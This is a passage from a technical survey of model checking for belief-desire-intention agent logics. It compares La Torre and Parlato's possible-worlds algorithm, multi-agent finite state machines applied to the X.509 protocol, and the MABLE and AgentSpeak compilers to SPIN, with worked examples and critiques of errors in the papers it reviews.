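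The links do not depend on the world the robot is actually in, so its beliefs can be false. In the world with beer and no visitor, a ring still makes the robot believe that someone is there.

Modelling the robot's desires requires two more worlds, one of which is labelled as high reward. In both, the robot cannot go directly between the refrigerator and the door, because it does not want to abandon one errand for the other. The desire automaton leads to the high-reward world unless the robot goes for another beer right after getting one, in which case it leads to the other world. La Torre and Parlato only sketch intentions, as further worlds that narrow down the desired ones.

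The example also shows how easily a hand-made relation can go wrong. In the four belief worlds, the robot can go straight from the refrigerator to the door. The desire worlds don't contain the time point this move leads to, and a link may only join worlds that both contain the current time point. After the move, the robot therefore has no desire links, so D φ is true for every φ, including contradictions.

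The specifications have a similar problem. La Torre and Parlato give AG(B beer → EF fetched), "whenever the robot believes there is beer, it can possibly bring it back", as true in the world with beer and no visitor. They give AG(B beer → EG fetched), where the robot could bring back beer at every step, as false. But every row of the table includes a world without beer, so the robot never believes there is beer, and both formulas are vacuously true. Weakening "believes there is beer" to "considers it possible that there is beer", ¬B ¬beer, gives the stated verdicts.

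### Tracking all the worlds at once

To evaluate B φ, a checker has to jump to another world at the *same* time point. It therefore needs to know where that other world would be after the same sequence of events. La Torre and Parlato's algorithm keeps track of this by building a product graph. With n worlds, a vertex consists of:

- a marker for the current world;
- the current state of each of the n worlds, or a dummy symbol for a world that does not contain this time point;
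- the current states of the three automata for belief, desire and intention.

A time step moves all the worlds and automata on the same event. A belief link moves only the marker, which can go to any world that the belief automaton's current state allows. Desire and intention links work the same way.

The rest is the CTL labelling algorithm with one added rule, which labels a vertex with B φ if all the vertices its belief links lead to are labelled φ. The algorithm evaluates temporal operators using only time steps.

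The specification AG(B ¬beer → AG B ¬beer) means "once the robot believes there is no beer, it always will". The algorithm marks ¬beer wherever the current world is one of the two without beer. It then marks B ¬beer at every vertex where the belief automaton is in a state from the last two rows of the table. No event leads out of those rows, so the algorithm also marks these vertices AG B ¬beer, and the specification is true. The same specification with person in place of ¬beer is false. After the bell rings and the robot goes to the door and opens it, all four worlds are linked again, so B person no longer holds.

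With the four belief worlds and only the belief automaton, the graph could have up to 4 × 3⁴ × 12 = 3,888 vertices. Only 48 are reachable, because the four copies have identical transitions and are always in the same state. This reduction does not occur when the worlds evolve differently. In general, the number of vertices is of the order n·χⁿ·η³, where n is the number of worlds, χ the number of states in the largest world and η the number in the largest automaton. Ten worlds of ten states each have a hundred states in total, but their product can have a hundred billion vertices before the automata are counted.

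### Why the problem is PSPACE-complete

For CTL with the three mental operators, the algorithm takes time exponential in the number of worlds but polynomial in the length of the formula and the size of the automata. For CTL*, the time is also exponential in the length of the formula. La Torre and Parlato prove that both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input and are as hard as any problem that can be solved this way. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

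Storing the product graph would exceed polynomial memory. A checker can stay within that limit by generating vertices as needed and recomputing the truth of a subformula each time the search needs it. At any moment, the number of unfinished computations is at most the nesting depth of the formula.

The hardness proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, such as ∀x₁ ∃x₂ (x₁ ↔ x₂), into model-checking problems. Each variable has its own world. All worlds take the same branches, but world i records only the choice made at step i. At the end, a fact pᵢ is true in world i if that choice was "true". Another fact, aᵢ, is true only in world i and so identifies it. The belief relation always links every world to all worlds, including itself, so B(aᵢ → pᵢ) is true exactly when xᵢ is true. The example becomes AX EX (B(a₁ → p₁) ↔ B(a₂ → p₂)). Each world needs only a few states per step, but together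 the n worlds can record all 2ⁿ combinations of values.

The proof uses one mental operator, a relation that never changes, and "next" as the only temporal operator. The difficulty comes from the number of worlds, not from elaborate beliefs.

For CTL*, the mental operators do not change the complexity class, since checking CTL* is PSPACE-complete without them. For CTL they make a large difference, because ordinary CTL checking takes polynomial time. A purely temporal formula is evaluated within one world, so a checker can ignore the others. A single belief operator is enough to make the worlds' joint positions matter, but the input lists only the individual worlds. The number of joint positions can grow exponentially with the number of worlds, which is the familiar state explosion with worlds in place of components. If the input were the whole product graph, labelling it would again take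 polynomial time.

The same explanation accounts for the 1993 bounds. In a model with finitely many time points, an algorithm can go through a list of every world at every time point, with all its links, in time polynomial in the length of the list. La Torre and Parlato's input is far more compact and covers infinitely many time points, so the two results do not conflict. Neither shows that belief is inherently easy or hard to check. A modeller who needs only three or four worlds can still expect polynomial time with CTL.

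### The prototype

La Torre and Parlato implemented the CTL version in Getafix, a model checker for Boolean programs that translates its input into fixpoint equations. Mucke, a BDD-based μ-calculus checker, then evaluates the equations. Schild's embedding suggests much this kind of reuse. On simple benchmarks derived from the robot example, each run took less than a second and used negligible memory. *A Fixed-point Model-checker for BDI Logics over Finite-state Worlds* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020), a second paper, describes the tool as a proof of concept and its evaluations as preliminary. The benchmarks don't test the exponential growth in the number of worlds, and La Torre and Parlato add that the BDDs still need better variable orderings.

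As printed, the equations also cannot confirm that p always holds on a loop, and loops are what distinguish these models from the finite ones of 1993. The solver starts with an empty relation and only ever adds entries, so it cannot treat "not yet marked" as "false". La Torre and Parlato therefore have it derive two kinds of entries, "φ is true at u" and "φ is false at u". Their rule adds "EF p is false at u" if p is false at u and EF p is already recorded as false at all of u's successors. If p is false at a vertex that is its own only successor, EF p is false there too, but the rule lets the solver record this only if it is already recorded, so it never does. AG p abbreviates ¬EF ¬p, so confirming it on a loop requires an entry of this kind. A routine repair is to compute all the "true" entries for a subformula first and count everything left over as false, and the tool itself may do this.

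### Where the links come from

The most common objection to this semantics concerns its input. Nothing in the beer example is taken from a robot. La Torre and Parlato decided that a ring makes it believe in a visitor and that opening the door makes it agnostic again. If the real control program kept its visitor flag set until midnight, the checker would be verifying a different robot. Su, Sattar and colleagues, in *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*, grant that some of these logics reduce to the μ-calculus, but write that it is still unclear how to get the three relations from specific agent programs. (Their own alternative derives them from local states and sets of runs.)

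All model checking starts from a description that somebody wrote, and any such description can be wrong, including a Promela model of a protocol. But an engineer can compare the transitions in a Promela model with what the system does, and a wrong transition will sooner or later show up as behaviour that the model does not allow. A wrong belief link implies no behaviour by itself, so an engineer has no way to detect it unless the belief relation is grounded in Wooldridge's sense.

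In 1995, Rao and Georgeff showed that the belief, desire and intention relations need not be arbitrary, by deriving them from a decision tree. Such a tree has nodes for the agent's choices, nodes for chance events, and payoffs at the ends. They remove the chance nodes one at a time and make a separate copy of the tree for each outcome. These copies are the belief worlds, each with a probability. The payoffs give the desire worlds. A decision rule, such as maximising expected utility, picks the best paths, which form the intention worlds. However, the relations come from the designer's analysis of the decision, which the agent's code may not follow.

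*Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems* (Bourahla and Benmohamed, 2005) does start from programs. It defines a small language in which an agent can test and assign beliefs, and a tool that builds one world per agent from its program. The tool then links each state to the states of another agent's world that fit all the belief statements marked true in it. In the paper's example, a sender passes news to a receiver and waits for an acknowledgement, after which the sender's program sets "the receiver believes p" to true. The tool can derive the link from the program only because the programmer wrote the belief into it. The paper also assumes that the network's picture of the two agents is accurate. Under these conditions, the link adds little to the stored belief, which other methods check directly.

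The objection is strongest against relations drawn freely by hand, which La Torre and Parlato's format does not require. Suppose the robot's program stores two bits. The bell sets the first and opening the door clears it, while an empty refrigerator sets the second. Two bits and three positions give twelve combinations, which are exactly the states of the belief automaton. A tool could extract that automaton from the code, but the modeller would still have to say which worlds each setting of the bits rules out.

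## Multi-agent finite state machines, which model beliefs as nested processes

In the branching-worlds approach, someone has to specify which worlds an agent considers possible. Benerecetti, Giunchiglia and Serafini (1998), in *Model checking multiagent systems*, proposed a method that computes most of this specification. It uses a separate transition system to represent how Alice believes Bob can behave. Benerecetti, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2000), in *A Logic of Belief and a Model Checking Algorithm for Security Protocols*, extended the method and applied it to an authentication protocol. The modeller marks a few beliefs in Alice's own states, and a fixed rule uses these marks to determine which of Bob's states she considers possible. An ordinary CTL checker performs most of the remaining computation.

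### Views and chains

B₁ means "Alice believes" and B₂ means "Bob believes". A view is a finite string of these operators. Each view has its own transition system, called a process.

| View | What its process describes |
| --- | --- |
| ε (the empty string) | the whole system, as an outside observer sees it |
| B₁ | Alice |
| B₁B₂ | Bob, as Alice pictures him |
| B₁B₂B₁ | Alice, as she thinks Bob pictures her |

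Each view also has its own language of CTL formulas over the view's basic facts and belief atoms. B₂ φ is a belief atom at view B₁ if φ is a formula in the language of view B₁B₂. It is called an atom because the CTL procedures do not analyze its internal structure. The family of languages is called MATL, for MultiAgent Temporal Logic.

The formula p at view B₁ means that Alice believes p, while at view B₂ it means that Bob does. Conversely, B₂ p at view B₁ and p at view B₁B₂ both mean that Alice believes that Bob believes p, so their truth values have to agree. MATL ensures this with chains. A chain picks one state from the process at ε, one from B₁, one from B₁B₂, and so on down a string of operators. A model is a non-empty set of chains that meets two compatibility conditions:

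1. B₂ φ is true in a state at view B₁ if and only if φ is true in every state at view B₁B₂ that a chain connects to it. The same goes for all other views and agents.
2. If a chain passes through one state of a process, then every other state of that process has a chain through it too.

The first condition is Hintikka's rule with chains as the links. We need the second for formulas such as EX B₂ p. To evaluate that formula, we need to know what Alice believes in the next state, so there must be chains from that state too.

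### Explicit and implicit beliefs

There are infinitely many belief atoms, but the label on a state has to be finite. The modeller therefore chooses a finite list of *explicit* belief atoms for each view and each agent, and marks in every state which of them are true. All other belief atoms are *implicit*, and their truth values follow from the marks:

B₂ ψ is true in a state s of Alice's process if and only if ψ is true in every reachable state of her picture of Bob that fits s. A state fits s if φ is true in it for every explicit atom B₂ φ marked in s.

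A multi-agent finite state machine consists of a finite set of views, each with a list of explicit atoms and one or more finite processes. If Alice does not know which of two programs Bob is running, her view of him can contain a process for each program, and she believes only what is true in the compatible states of both processes.

Suppose Alice emails Bob a file and may later get a delivery receipt. Her only explicit atom is B₂ got ("Bob believes that he has got the file"), which becomes true when she gets the receipt.

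| Process | State | Label | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | a0 (initial) | none | a1 |
| Alice | a1 | sent | a1, a2 |
| Alice | a2 | sent, B₂ got | a2 |
| Her picture of Bob | b0 (initial) | none | b0, b1 |
| Her picture of Bob | b1 | got | b2 |
| Her picture of Bob | b2 | got, replied | b2 |

In a2, the states b1 and b2 fit. Bob inevitably replies from either state, so B₂ AF replied is true, but B₂ replied is false because he has not replied yet in b1. In a1, no explicit atom is marked, so all three of Bob's states fit, and B₂ AF replied is false because Bob could stay in b0 forever.

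### The algorithm

To check EF B₂ AF replied at view B₁ ("Alice may come to believe that Bob will inevitably reply"), the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It lists the subformulas and treats each belief atom as a single unit. Here they are EF B₂ AF replied and B₂ AF replied.
2. It finds the implicit belief atoms in the list, removes the belief operator from each, and calls itself on the view below with what is left. Here it goes to view B₁B₂ with AF replied. That formula contains no belief atoms, so a CTL checker can label Bob's states immediately, and it marks b1 and b2.
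3. Back in Alice's process, it looks up which of Bob's states fit each of her states. If all of them carry the label AF replied, it adds the label B₂ AF replied to her state. Only a2 gets it.
4. It runs the CTL checker on Alice's process, with the new label as an ordinary proposition. From a0 she can reach a2, so the formula is true.

Each recursive call removes one belief operator, so the algorithm terminates. Benerecetti and colleagues also prove that its labels match the rule for implicit beliefs. They use NuSMV in the last step, but any CTL checker would work, since the algorithm uses it as a black box. *NuMAS*, a talk abstract, describes a symbolic checker for MATL built from NuSMV's own components.

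The 1998 paper calls the algorithm very efficient. Looking up the fitting states takes at most one comparison for each pair of states from two neighbouring views. In contrast, La Torre and Parlato's product graph can grow exponentially with the number of worlds.

The algorithm avoids this growth because it doesn't keep the processes in step. Rao and Georgeff's belief links lead to other worlds at the same time point, but here they lead to any reachable state that fits, whatever the time. In the example, Alice's model of Bob has him reply one step after he gets the file, so two steps after the receipt she could work out that he has replied. But she is still in a2, where b1 fits, so B₂ replied remains false. To let her draw the conclusion, the modeller has to add a later state to her process and mark B₂ replied in it.

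### Reusing a process for deeper beliefs

With three agents and beliefs nested up to three deep, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 views, each of which needs a process. The 1998 version used a finite tree of views, which also limits in advance how deeply a specification can nest beliefs. *Model checking security protocols using a logic of belief* (Benerecetti and Giunchiglia, 2000) used that version to formalise the Andrew authentication protocol. According to the X.509 paper, the version's limited expressive power restricted the analysis.

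The 2000 version replaces the tree with a graph that may contain cycles. A view outside the finite set can use the process of a view inside it. Benerecetti and colleagues assume that honest participants follow a security protocol, which is public, so Alice's view of Bob can be the same process as Bob himself. B₁B₂ then uses the process of B₂, and B₂B₁ uses that of B₁, so three processes are enough for the observer, Alice and Bob. To evaluate "Alice believes that Bob believes that Alice believes p", the checker jumps from the observer to Alice, then to Bob, then back to Alice, where it looks up p. The jumps end despite the cycle because a formula has only finitely many belief operators. To keep the definitions simple, this version does not allow explicit atoms to contain further beliefs.

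With borrowing, every agent is right about how the others can behave. Alice can still be wrong about which state Bob is in, because the modeller chooses which beliefs to mark and they need not be true. But she cannot suspect Bob of running a different protocol unless the modeller writes another process for that.

A missing process can make belief formulas vacuously true, which is easy to overlook. The X.509 example links each participant only to its beliefs about the other, so it has no process for B₁B₁, Alice's view of herself. The rule for implicit beliefs quantifies over all fitting states. Since there are none here, "Alice believes that she believes φ" is true for every φ that is not on the explicit list, including contradictions.

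### The X.509 protocol

The X.509 protocol comes from a draft recommendation of the telecommunications standards body CCITT. Two parties who know each other's public keys use it to exchange signed data. In the simplified form that Benerecetti and colleagues use, it has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob a timestamp, a nonce (a number newly created for this session), data Xa, and secret data Ya encrypted with Bob's public key. She signs the whole message.
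2. Bob replies with his own timestamp and nonce, Alice's nonce, data Xb, and secret data Yb encrypted with her public key. He signs the whole message.
3. Alice signs Bob's nonce and sends it back.

The basic facts of Alice's process include "Alice has sent message 1", "Alice has received message 2" and "message 2 is fresh". The explicit beliefs are about who has sent or received which message. The specification is that once Alice has sent message 3, she believes that Bob recently said Xb and Yb:

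AG(sent₃ → B₁ says Xb ∧ B₁ says Yb)

Here "says M" abbreviates fresh M ∧ B₂ sent M, meaning that M is fresh and Bob believes that he has sent it.

B₁ says Xb is implicit because it contains a belief within a belief. For each of the observer's states, the checker goes to the compatible states of Alice's process and tests fresh Xb ∧ B₂ sent Xb there. It reads fresh Xb from the label, and B₂ sent Xb too if that is explicit. If the modeller has listed only "Bob believes that he has sent message 2", the checker goes to the states of Bob's process where he has sent message 2 and tests whether he has sent Xb in all of them.

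Benerecetti and colleagues do not report running a checker on this formula. But when they explain chains, they describe a state in which Alice does *not* believe that Bob says Yb, because Yb is not fresh in some of the states that fit. This agrees with the analysis they set out to formalise. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990) worked by hand in a logic of belief and could prove that Alice believes that Bob believes Xb, but not that she believes that Bob believes Yb. On that analysis, the formula should be false because of its second half.

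The two papers give different reasons. Burrows and colleagues point out that Bob signs Yb only after it has been encrypted, so his signature does not show that he knows what it contains. Someone could intercept a message, remove the signature, and sign the encrypted part without being able to read it. The simplest fix is to sign the secret data before encrypting it. In the state that Benerecetti and colleagues describe, Alice does believe that Bob believes he has sent Yb, and only freshness is missing. This fits their model of her beliefs, which represents Bob as a process that follows the protocol and so never signs data it cannot read. The verdict on Yb therefore depends on when the modeller marks fresh Yb as true in Alice's process, not on the problem that Burrows and colleagues identified.

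Burrows and colleagues found a second flaw, in what Bob can believe about Alice. The standard suggests that he need not check the timestamp in message 1. Without that check, he can conclude only that Alice once said Xa, perhaps long ago. An intruder can exploit this in four moves:

1. The intruder sends Bob an old message 1 from Alice, and Bob answers with a new nonce.
2. The intruder gets Alice to start a separate session with the intruder.
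3. In that session, the intruder uses Bob's nonce as its own. Alice signs it and sends it back.
4. The intruder forwards the signed nonce to Bob, who takes it as proof that Alice has just contacted him.

Including Bob's name in message 3 would prevent the attack.

Other model checkers for security protocols include an intruder in the model and search for an attack like this one. Benerecetti and colleagues leave the intruder out because they argue that a trace of an attack may not make clear what is wrong with the protocol. A failed belief formula can show more directly what is missing, such as evidence that Xa is recent. But a model of Alice, Bob and a single session cannot produce the attack, because the attack requires a third party and a second session.

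### Whether this is still possible-worlds semantics

Su (2004), in *Model Checking Temporal Logics of Knowledge in Distributed Systems*, objects that these logics have "an unusual (non-Kripke) semantics". (Kripke semantics is the possible-worlds account, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke.) The objection has little force for implicit beliefs, because their rule becomes the usual possible-worlds rule if we call a state of Alice's picture of Bob accessible when it fits her current state. This accessibility relation is also partly grounded, because it comes from what is marked in her state.

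Explicit beliefs, by contrast, are true only where the modeller marks them. Suppose B₂ p and B₂(p ∨ q) are both on the list of explicit beliefs, and the modeller marks only the first in some state. Then B₂(p ∨ q) is false there, although p ∨ q is true in every state that fits. B₂(q ∨ p) is not on the list, so the checker computes it and finds it true. The result therefore depends on the order in which the modeller writes "p or q". The compatibility conditions on chains rule out such combinations, but the definition of a multi-agent finite state machine does not enforce those conditions. The correctness proof shows only that the algorithm follows that definition, so it does not exclude these combinations either.

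Such gaps may be accurate for an agent program that actually stores its beliefs as formulas, and a syntactic account of belief would accept them. But the implicit beliefs are then too broad, because they include everything that follows from the stored ones.

### Building the worlds from programs

The tool by Bourahla and Benmohamed, which builds worlds and belief links from agent programs, uses much the same rule as for implicit beliefs, but with worlds in place of processes. It also covers desires and intentions, and adds a step that removes inconsistent labels. Their programming language has assignments, loops, choices, external actions and "if" statements whose conditions can be any formula of the logic. If a program tests whether agent j believes p, the outcome depends on what the agent running the program believes about j, not on what j actually believes. Each statement also translates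 into logic, where performing an action counts as intending it.

The belief statements in a program serve as explicit atoms. After linking the worlds, the tool deletes every state in which one of these statements is marked false even though its argument is true in all the linked states. For example, it would delete the state with B₂ p but without B₂(p ∨ q).

In the sender and receiver example, the sender reports whether p is true, but stays silent if it believes that the receiver already knows. A third program models the network. The network's world is at the root and has links to a world for the sender and one for the receiver. The sender's world has links to its own copy of the receiver's world. After an acknowledgement of p, the sender's program arbitrarily sets either "the receiver believes p" or "the receiver believes p or q" to true. After an acknowledgement of ¬p, it chooses between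 "the receiver believes q" and "the receiver believes p or q" in the same way.

Bourahla and Benmohamed report that the tool deletes two states from the sender's world. By their rule, these must be the states where only "the receiver believes p" or only "the receiver believes q" is marked. In both, "the receiver believes p or q" should also be true. After the deletion, the sender can never believe that the receiver believes p, even though its program contains an instruction to adopt that belief. The tool has made the model consistent by removing behaviour that the program allows. It could have kept the two states by adding the missing beliefs to them instead.

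This also affects the specifications. Bourahla and Benmohamed propose two properties to check but don't report whether either holds. The first is that the sender will eventually believe either that the receiver believes p or that the receiver believes ¬p. No remaining state satisfies either disjunct, so the property is false.

They describe the preliminary results of their symbolic checker as "extremely promising" but report no running times. The printed algorithm also has two errors in its temporal part, though the implementation may not have them. For EX p, it returns only states that satisfy p themselves, and for "until" it swaps the two arguments. They could have avoided both errors by leaving the temporal operators to an existing checker, as Benerecetti and colleagues do.

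## MABLE and AgentSpeak, which compile agent programs for SPIN

If a program stores what its agent believes, a checker can look the belief up instead of computing it from other worlds or processes. In the early 2000s Michael Wooldridge, Michael Fisher and their colleagues built two compilers on this idea. One compiles MABLE, a language they designed for verification, and the other compiles AgentSpeak, an existing language for BDI agents. Both produce Promela, SPIN's input language, and turn beliefs, desires and intentions into program variables. "Agent a believes p" then describes the current state, just as "x = 3" does, so an unmodified SPIN can evaluate it.

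### Mental states as data in MABLE

MABLE dates from 2002, and Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) describe it most fully in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*. It looks like C, with loops, conditionals and functions. They considered an object-oriented language like Java, but every Promela model would then have had to contain an interpreter for it, which would almost certainly have made the state space too large.

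Each agent has sets of facts that represent its beliefs, desires and intentions. The statement `assert` adds a fact, `retract` removes one, and a program can branch on what the sets contain. An agent also learns the value of a "global" variable by observing it or writing to it, and this belief becomes false if another agent then changes the variable. In the branching-worlds approach, by contrast, the modeller has to add false beliefs explicitly.

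MABLE represents beliefs about other agents as nested sets. To test whether agent 2 believes that agent 1 believes a == 10, the program looks inside agent 2's belief set for the set representing agent 1's beliefs, and checks whether it contains a == 10. This inner set is separate from agent 1's own belief set, so agent 2 can be wrong about what agent 1 believes. The entries in these nested sets resemble the explicit beliefs of a multi-agent finite state machine, but they have no underlying process from which a checker could compute further beliefs.

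The compiler turns each agent into a Promela process. When a condition such as a == 10 appears inside a mental operator, the compiler introduces a new proposition for it and uses that proposition in the agent's data structures. Mental operators can also be nested. Two agents with three attitudes each give six operators, and there are 6³ = 216 ways to nest them three deep. Storing them all would take 216 bits for every condition, and each extra bit can double the number of states, so the compiler generates nested mental states only where they are needed.

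### One MABLE claim from source to verdict

A MABLE user writes specifications, called claims, in a linear-time BDI logic named MORA. It has "always", "eventually" and "until", the three mental operators, and quantifiers over finite sets such as the agents in the system. It also has an operator `happens`, which is true when a given statement is the next one that an agent will execute. The compiler translates a claim into LTL by four replacements:

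1. It expands quantifiers. "Every agent believes p" becomes a conjunction with one part per agent.
2. It replaces each mental operator with a test on the agent's data.
3. It gives each test a name, because SPIN's LTL formulas contain only propositions.
4. For each `happens`, it inserts a flag into the program, which becomes true just before the statement and false just after it.

The example that Wooldridge and colleagues work through is about sincerity. FIPA, a standards body for agent communication, requires an agent that sends an "inform" message to believe the content, but had no method for testing whether agents comply. In simplified form, the sender's program is:

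```
assert((believe agent1 (a == 10)));
choose(pick, 1, 2, 3);
if (pick == 1) { send(inform agent2 of (a == 10)); }
```

The second line picks one of the three numbers nondeterministically. The other two numbers lead to similar messages about other facts. The claim is that whenever agent1 is about to send this message, it believes a == 10.

Let b be the proposition for "agent1 believes a == 10" and h the flag for the send statement, which is true around the send. The claim becomes G(h → b). SPIN searches for a run on which h is true while b is false. There is none, because the first line of the program makes b true before the choice and nothing makes it false again, so the claim is valid.

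Wooldridge and colleagues then delete the first line, and the claim fails. In the counterexample, agent1 picks 1 and reaches the send while b is still false.

They had to change one more thing to get this result. MABLE keeps the meaning of each message type in a separate file, as a precondition that the sender waits for and a postcondition that becomes true when the message arrives. If the precondition of "inform" is that the sender believes the content, agent1 waits forever at the send and never says anything insincere. They therefore replaced the precondition with "true". (With the original precondition, the claim would probably have failed too, for a bad reason. The compiler sets h before the send, so h would stay true while agent1 waited.)

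The postcondition affects which claims about the receiver are valid. One version adds the message's content to the receiver's beliefs, so the claim that agent2 eventually believes a == 10 after the send is valid. Another version adds only the belief that the sender *intends* the receiver to believe the content, so whether the claim is valid depends on what the receiver's program does with that belief.

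Both claims are only about stored facts. The published program never declares a variable a, so nothing in the program makes agent1's belief true or false. The sincerity claim also covers only half of FIPA's condition, which also requires that the sender not already believe the receiver has an opinion on the matter.

A larger example, about 250 lines long, implements the Contract Net protocol, in which a manager advertises a task and two agents bid for it. Wooldridge and colleagues check that some agent eventually gets the task, and that an agent eventually performs it at a different reward from the one offered. They report that verifying each property took about six minutes on a 500 MHz PC. But the published code should fail the first property. The task has size 10, and each bidder's maximum size is 8, 10 or 15, chosen nondeterministically. If both get 8, both refuse and nobody does the task.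 The formula for the second property tests whether the offered reward, 5, is below a variable that the program sets to 65,535 when it starts comparing bids, so it is true whatever the agents bid.

### Belief, desire and intention in AgentSpeak

Rao published AgentSpeak in 1996. CASP, a toolkit that Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) describe in *Model Checking Multi-Agent Programs with CASP*, translates AgentSpeak programs into Promela or Java. An AgentSpeak program consists of initial beliefs and a list of plans, such as this one for a cleaning robot called r1:

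```
+garbage(r1) : checking(slots)
    <- !stop(check); !take(garb,r2); !continue(check).
```

The part before the colon is the event that triggers the plan, here a new belief that there is garbage at r1's position. The part after the colon is the context, which must follow from the robot's current beliefs. The second line is the body. An exclamation mark indicates a goal. When a plan reaches a goal, it pauses, and the interpreter creates an event for that goal, chooses a plan to achieve it, and puts the new plan on top of the paused one. An intention in AgentSpeak is such a stack of partly executed plans.

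The Promela version contains an interpreter that keeps beliefs, events and intentions in message channels of fixed length. The user must set the maximum number of beliefs, pending events and so on. These limits give a finite-state version of the language, called AgentSpeak(F). If an agent exceeds one of them, an assertion fails and the verification stops. Each agent repeatedly reads its messages, updates its beliefs, selects an event, and executes one step of a plan. SPIN explores every order in which the agents can take these steps.

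Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, defined the mental operators from the language's operational semantics, the rules that specify how a program executes. CASP uses the same definitions, which Bordini, Fisher and colleagues set out in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*:

- An agent **believes** φ if φ is in its belief base.
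- It **intends** φ if one of its stacks, running or paused, contains a plan that it adopted to achieve φ.
- It **desires** φ if it intends φ, or if an event asking for a plan to achieve φ is waiting.

When r1's plan reaches `!take(garb,r2)`, r1 desires to take the garbage to r2 but does not yet intend to. r1 intends to once the interpreter has chosen a plan for doing so, and still does while that plan waits for another plan to pick up the garbage. The intention ends when the chosen plan finishes its last step, whether or not the garbage has reached r2.

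An agent can also lose an intention by accident, because the interpreter discards any event that no plan fits, along with the paused stack that was waiting for such a plan. Strong realism requires an agent to believe that what it intends is possible, but AgentSpeak does not enforce this. A user can test for blind commitment, because the formula needs only "intends φ" and "believes φ". Single-minded commitment also needs "believes that φ is possible", which AgentSpeak cannot store as a belief.

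### Why the operators take only atomic formulas

CASP allows the mental operators only in front of atomic formulas such as garbage(r1), because the belief base contains nothing else to look up. A user can express "r1 believes p and q" as two separate look-ups. This does not work for "r1 believes p or q", because an agent may be sure that one is true without knowing which, and a set of atoms cannot represent that.

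The restriction also makes the translation to LTL simple. Whether r1 believes garbage(r1) depends only on the current state, so the whole expression can serve as a proposition in LTL. A formula such as "r1 believes that the garbage will eventually reach r2" describes a belief about the future, and the program has no data on such beliefs.

Beliefs about other agents' beliefs are missing for the same reason, since no AgentSpeak(F) agent has a copy of another's belief base. In the auction example from the CASP paper, one bidder tries to form an alliance with another after losing several auctions. One specification concerns both bidders believing that the alliance exists, but a user cannot specify that each believes the *other* believes it. The programmer could store an atom named believes(ag2, alliance), but the checker would treat it like any other atom, with no connection to what ag2 believes.

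### Stored beliefs and possible worlds

Suppose an agent stores two formulas, p and p → q, and nothing about r. Three readings of belief give different verdicts:

| Formula | Plain look-up | AgentSpeak's definition | Possible worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B q | false | false | true |
| ¬B r | true | true | true |
| B ¬r | false | true | false |

In the last column, the agent's alternatives are all the worlds where both stored formulas are true. All of them satisfy q, but only some satisfy r.

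The first row shows that looking up a belief involves no inference. (AgentSpeak(F) cannot store p → q as a belief. The nearest equivalent is a plan that adds q once the agent comes to believe p, and until that plan runs, the agent believes p but not q.) Lookup accurately captures what the program will act on, but relying on it to tell us what the agent could work out can be dangerous. An eavesdropper may store two facts that together reveal a key, and the property "the eavesdropper never believes the key" would still pass.

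The other two rows concern the distinction between not believing r and believing that r is false. A robot that has never heard of a door believes neither that the door is locked nor that it is unlocked. AgentSpeak's definition removes this distinction through a closed-world assumption, under which an agent believes ¬φ whenever φ is absent from its belief base. The agent in the example therefore also believes ¬q, even though its belief base implies q.

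Users cannot detect this with a CASP specification, because they can write ¬B q but not B ¬q. It still affects the agent's behaviour, because a plan with the context not(garbage(r1)) applies whenever r1 has no belief that there is garbage. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents a later framework that distinguishes the two kinds of negation.

### The cleaning robots

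The main published case study has two robots, r1 and r2, on a 5 × 5 grid. r1 searches the grid for garbage and carries what it finds to r2, which burns it. The garbage starts in random positions, and r1's arm may fail up to twice when picking up a piece. Bordini and colleagues checked six specifications, five of which were true.

The false specification had seemed right to the researchers. It requires that whenever r1 believes there is garbage at its position, there will eventually be garbage at r2's position. But r1 can drop the last piece next to r2 and perceive it there, and r2 can burn it before r1 next updates its beliefs. r1 then briefly believes there is garbage when there is none, and no more will ever arrive. The delay in updating beliefs comes from the interpreter's cycle, so someone drawing belief links by hand could easily have left it out.

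They report detailed figures for one of the true specifications: at some point r1 intends to continue checking and also believes that it is checking. This holds briefly near the end of the plan for continuing, when r1 has returned to where it found the garbage and has stored the belief that it is checking again, but has not yet moved on. They checked it both with SPIN and with Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for compiled Java programs:

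| | SPIN | JPF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States, random garbage | 333,413 | 236,946 |
| Memory, random garbage | 210.51 MB | 366.68 MB |
| Time, random garbage | 65.78 s | 18 h 49 min 16 s |
| Time, two pieces in fixed positions | 5.25 s | 76.63 s |

With random garbage, JPF took about a thousand times as long as SPIN, although it visited fewer states. JPF works on Java bytecode, which is far more detailed than a Promela model. But Java made the translation simpler and removed the need for most of the size limits. Bordini and colleagues used an old version of JPF and expected a specialised one to be at least ten times faster. A tenfold gain would still leave it about a hundred times slower than SPIN.

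The toolkit can also save time by removing plans that cannot affect the specification before model checking begins, a technique called slicing. *Model Checking Rational Agents* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) reports that slicing reduced time and memory by an average of 26 percent in a Mars rover example. The model checkers' built-in slicing could not find these reductions because it cannot use the meanings of the mental operators.

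### How close the model is to the running agent

Bordini and colleagues say their method verifies agent systems without the usual gap between design and implementation. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, object that it verifies an abstract version of the system instead of the real implementation. They also say the translation is hard to understand and the checking is inefficient.

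Bordini and colleagues have the better argument about beliefs. Plans and specifications in AgentSpeak use the same belief base, so a wrong belief, unlike a wrong hand-drawn link, is likely to make the agent act wrongly. Belief in AgentSpeak is therefore fully grounded in Wooldridge's sense.

Yang and Holvoet are right about the system as a whole. Users have to write the environment in Promela or Java and choose the size limits themselves. A deployed agent also runs on a different interpreter from the one in the Promela model, so a verification result applies to it only if the two interpreters behave alike. On efficiency, 333,413 states is a lot for a small grid and two robots, one of which has a single plan.

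Yang and Holvoet's own tool also compiles for an existing checker, translating vGOAL, a language for specifying the decisions of autonomous systems, into input for NuSMV. They prove that the generated transition system is equivalent to the vGOAL program. The tool also partly removes the limitation on inference, because it labels each state with everything that follows from an agent's beliefs and the rules in its knowledge base. If p → q is one of those rules, an agent that stores p counts as believing q.

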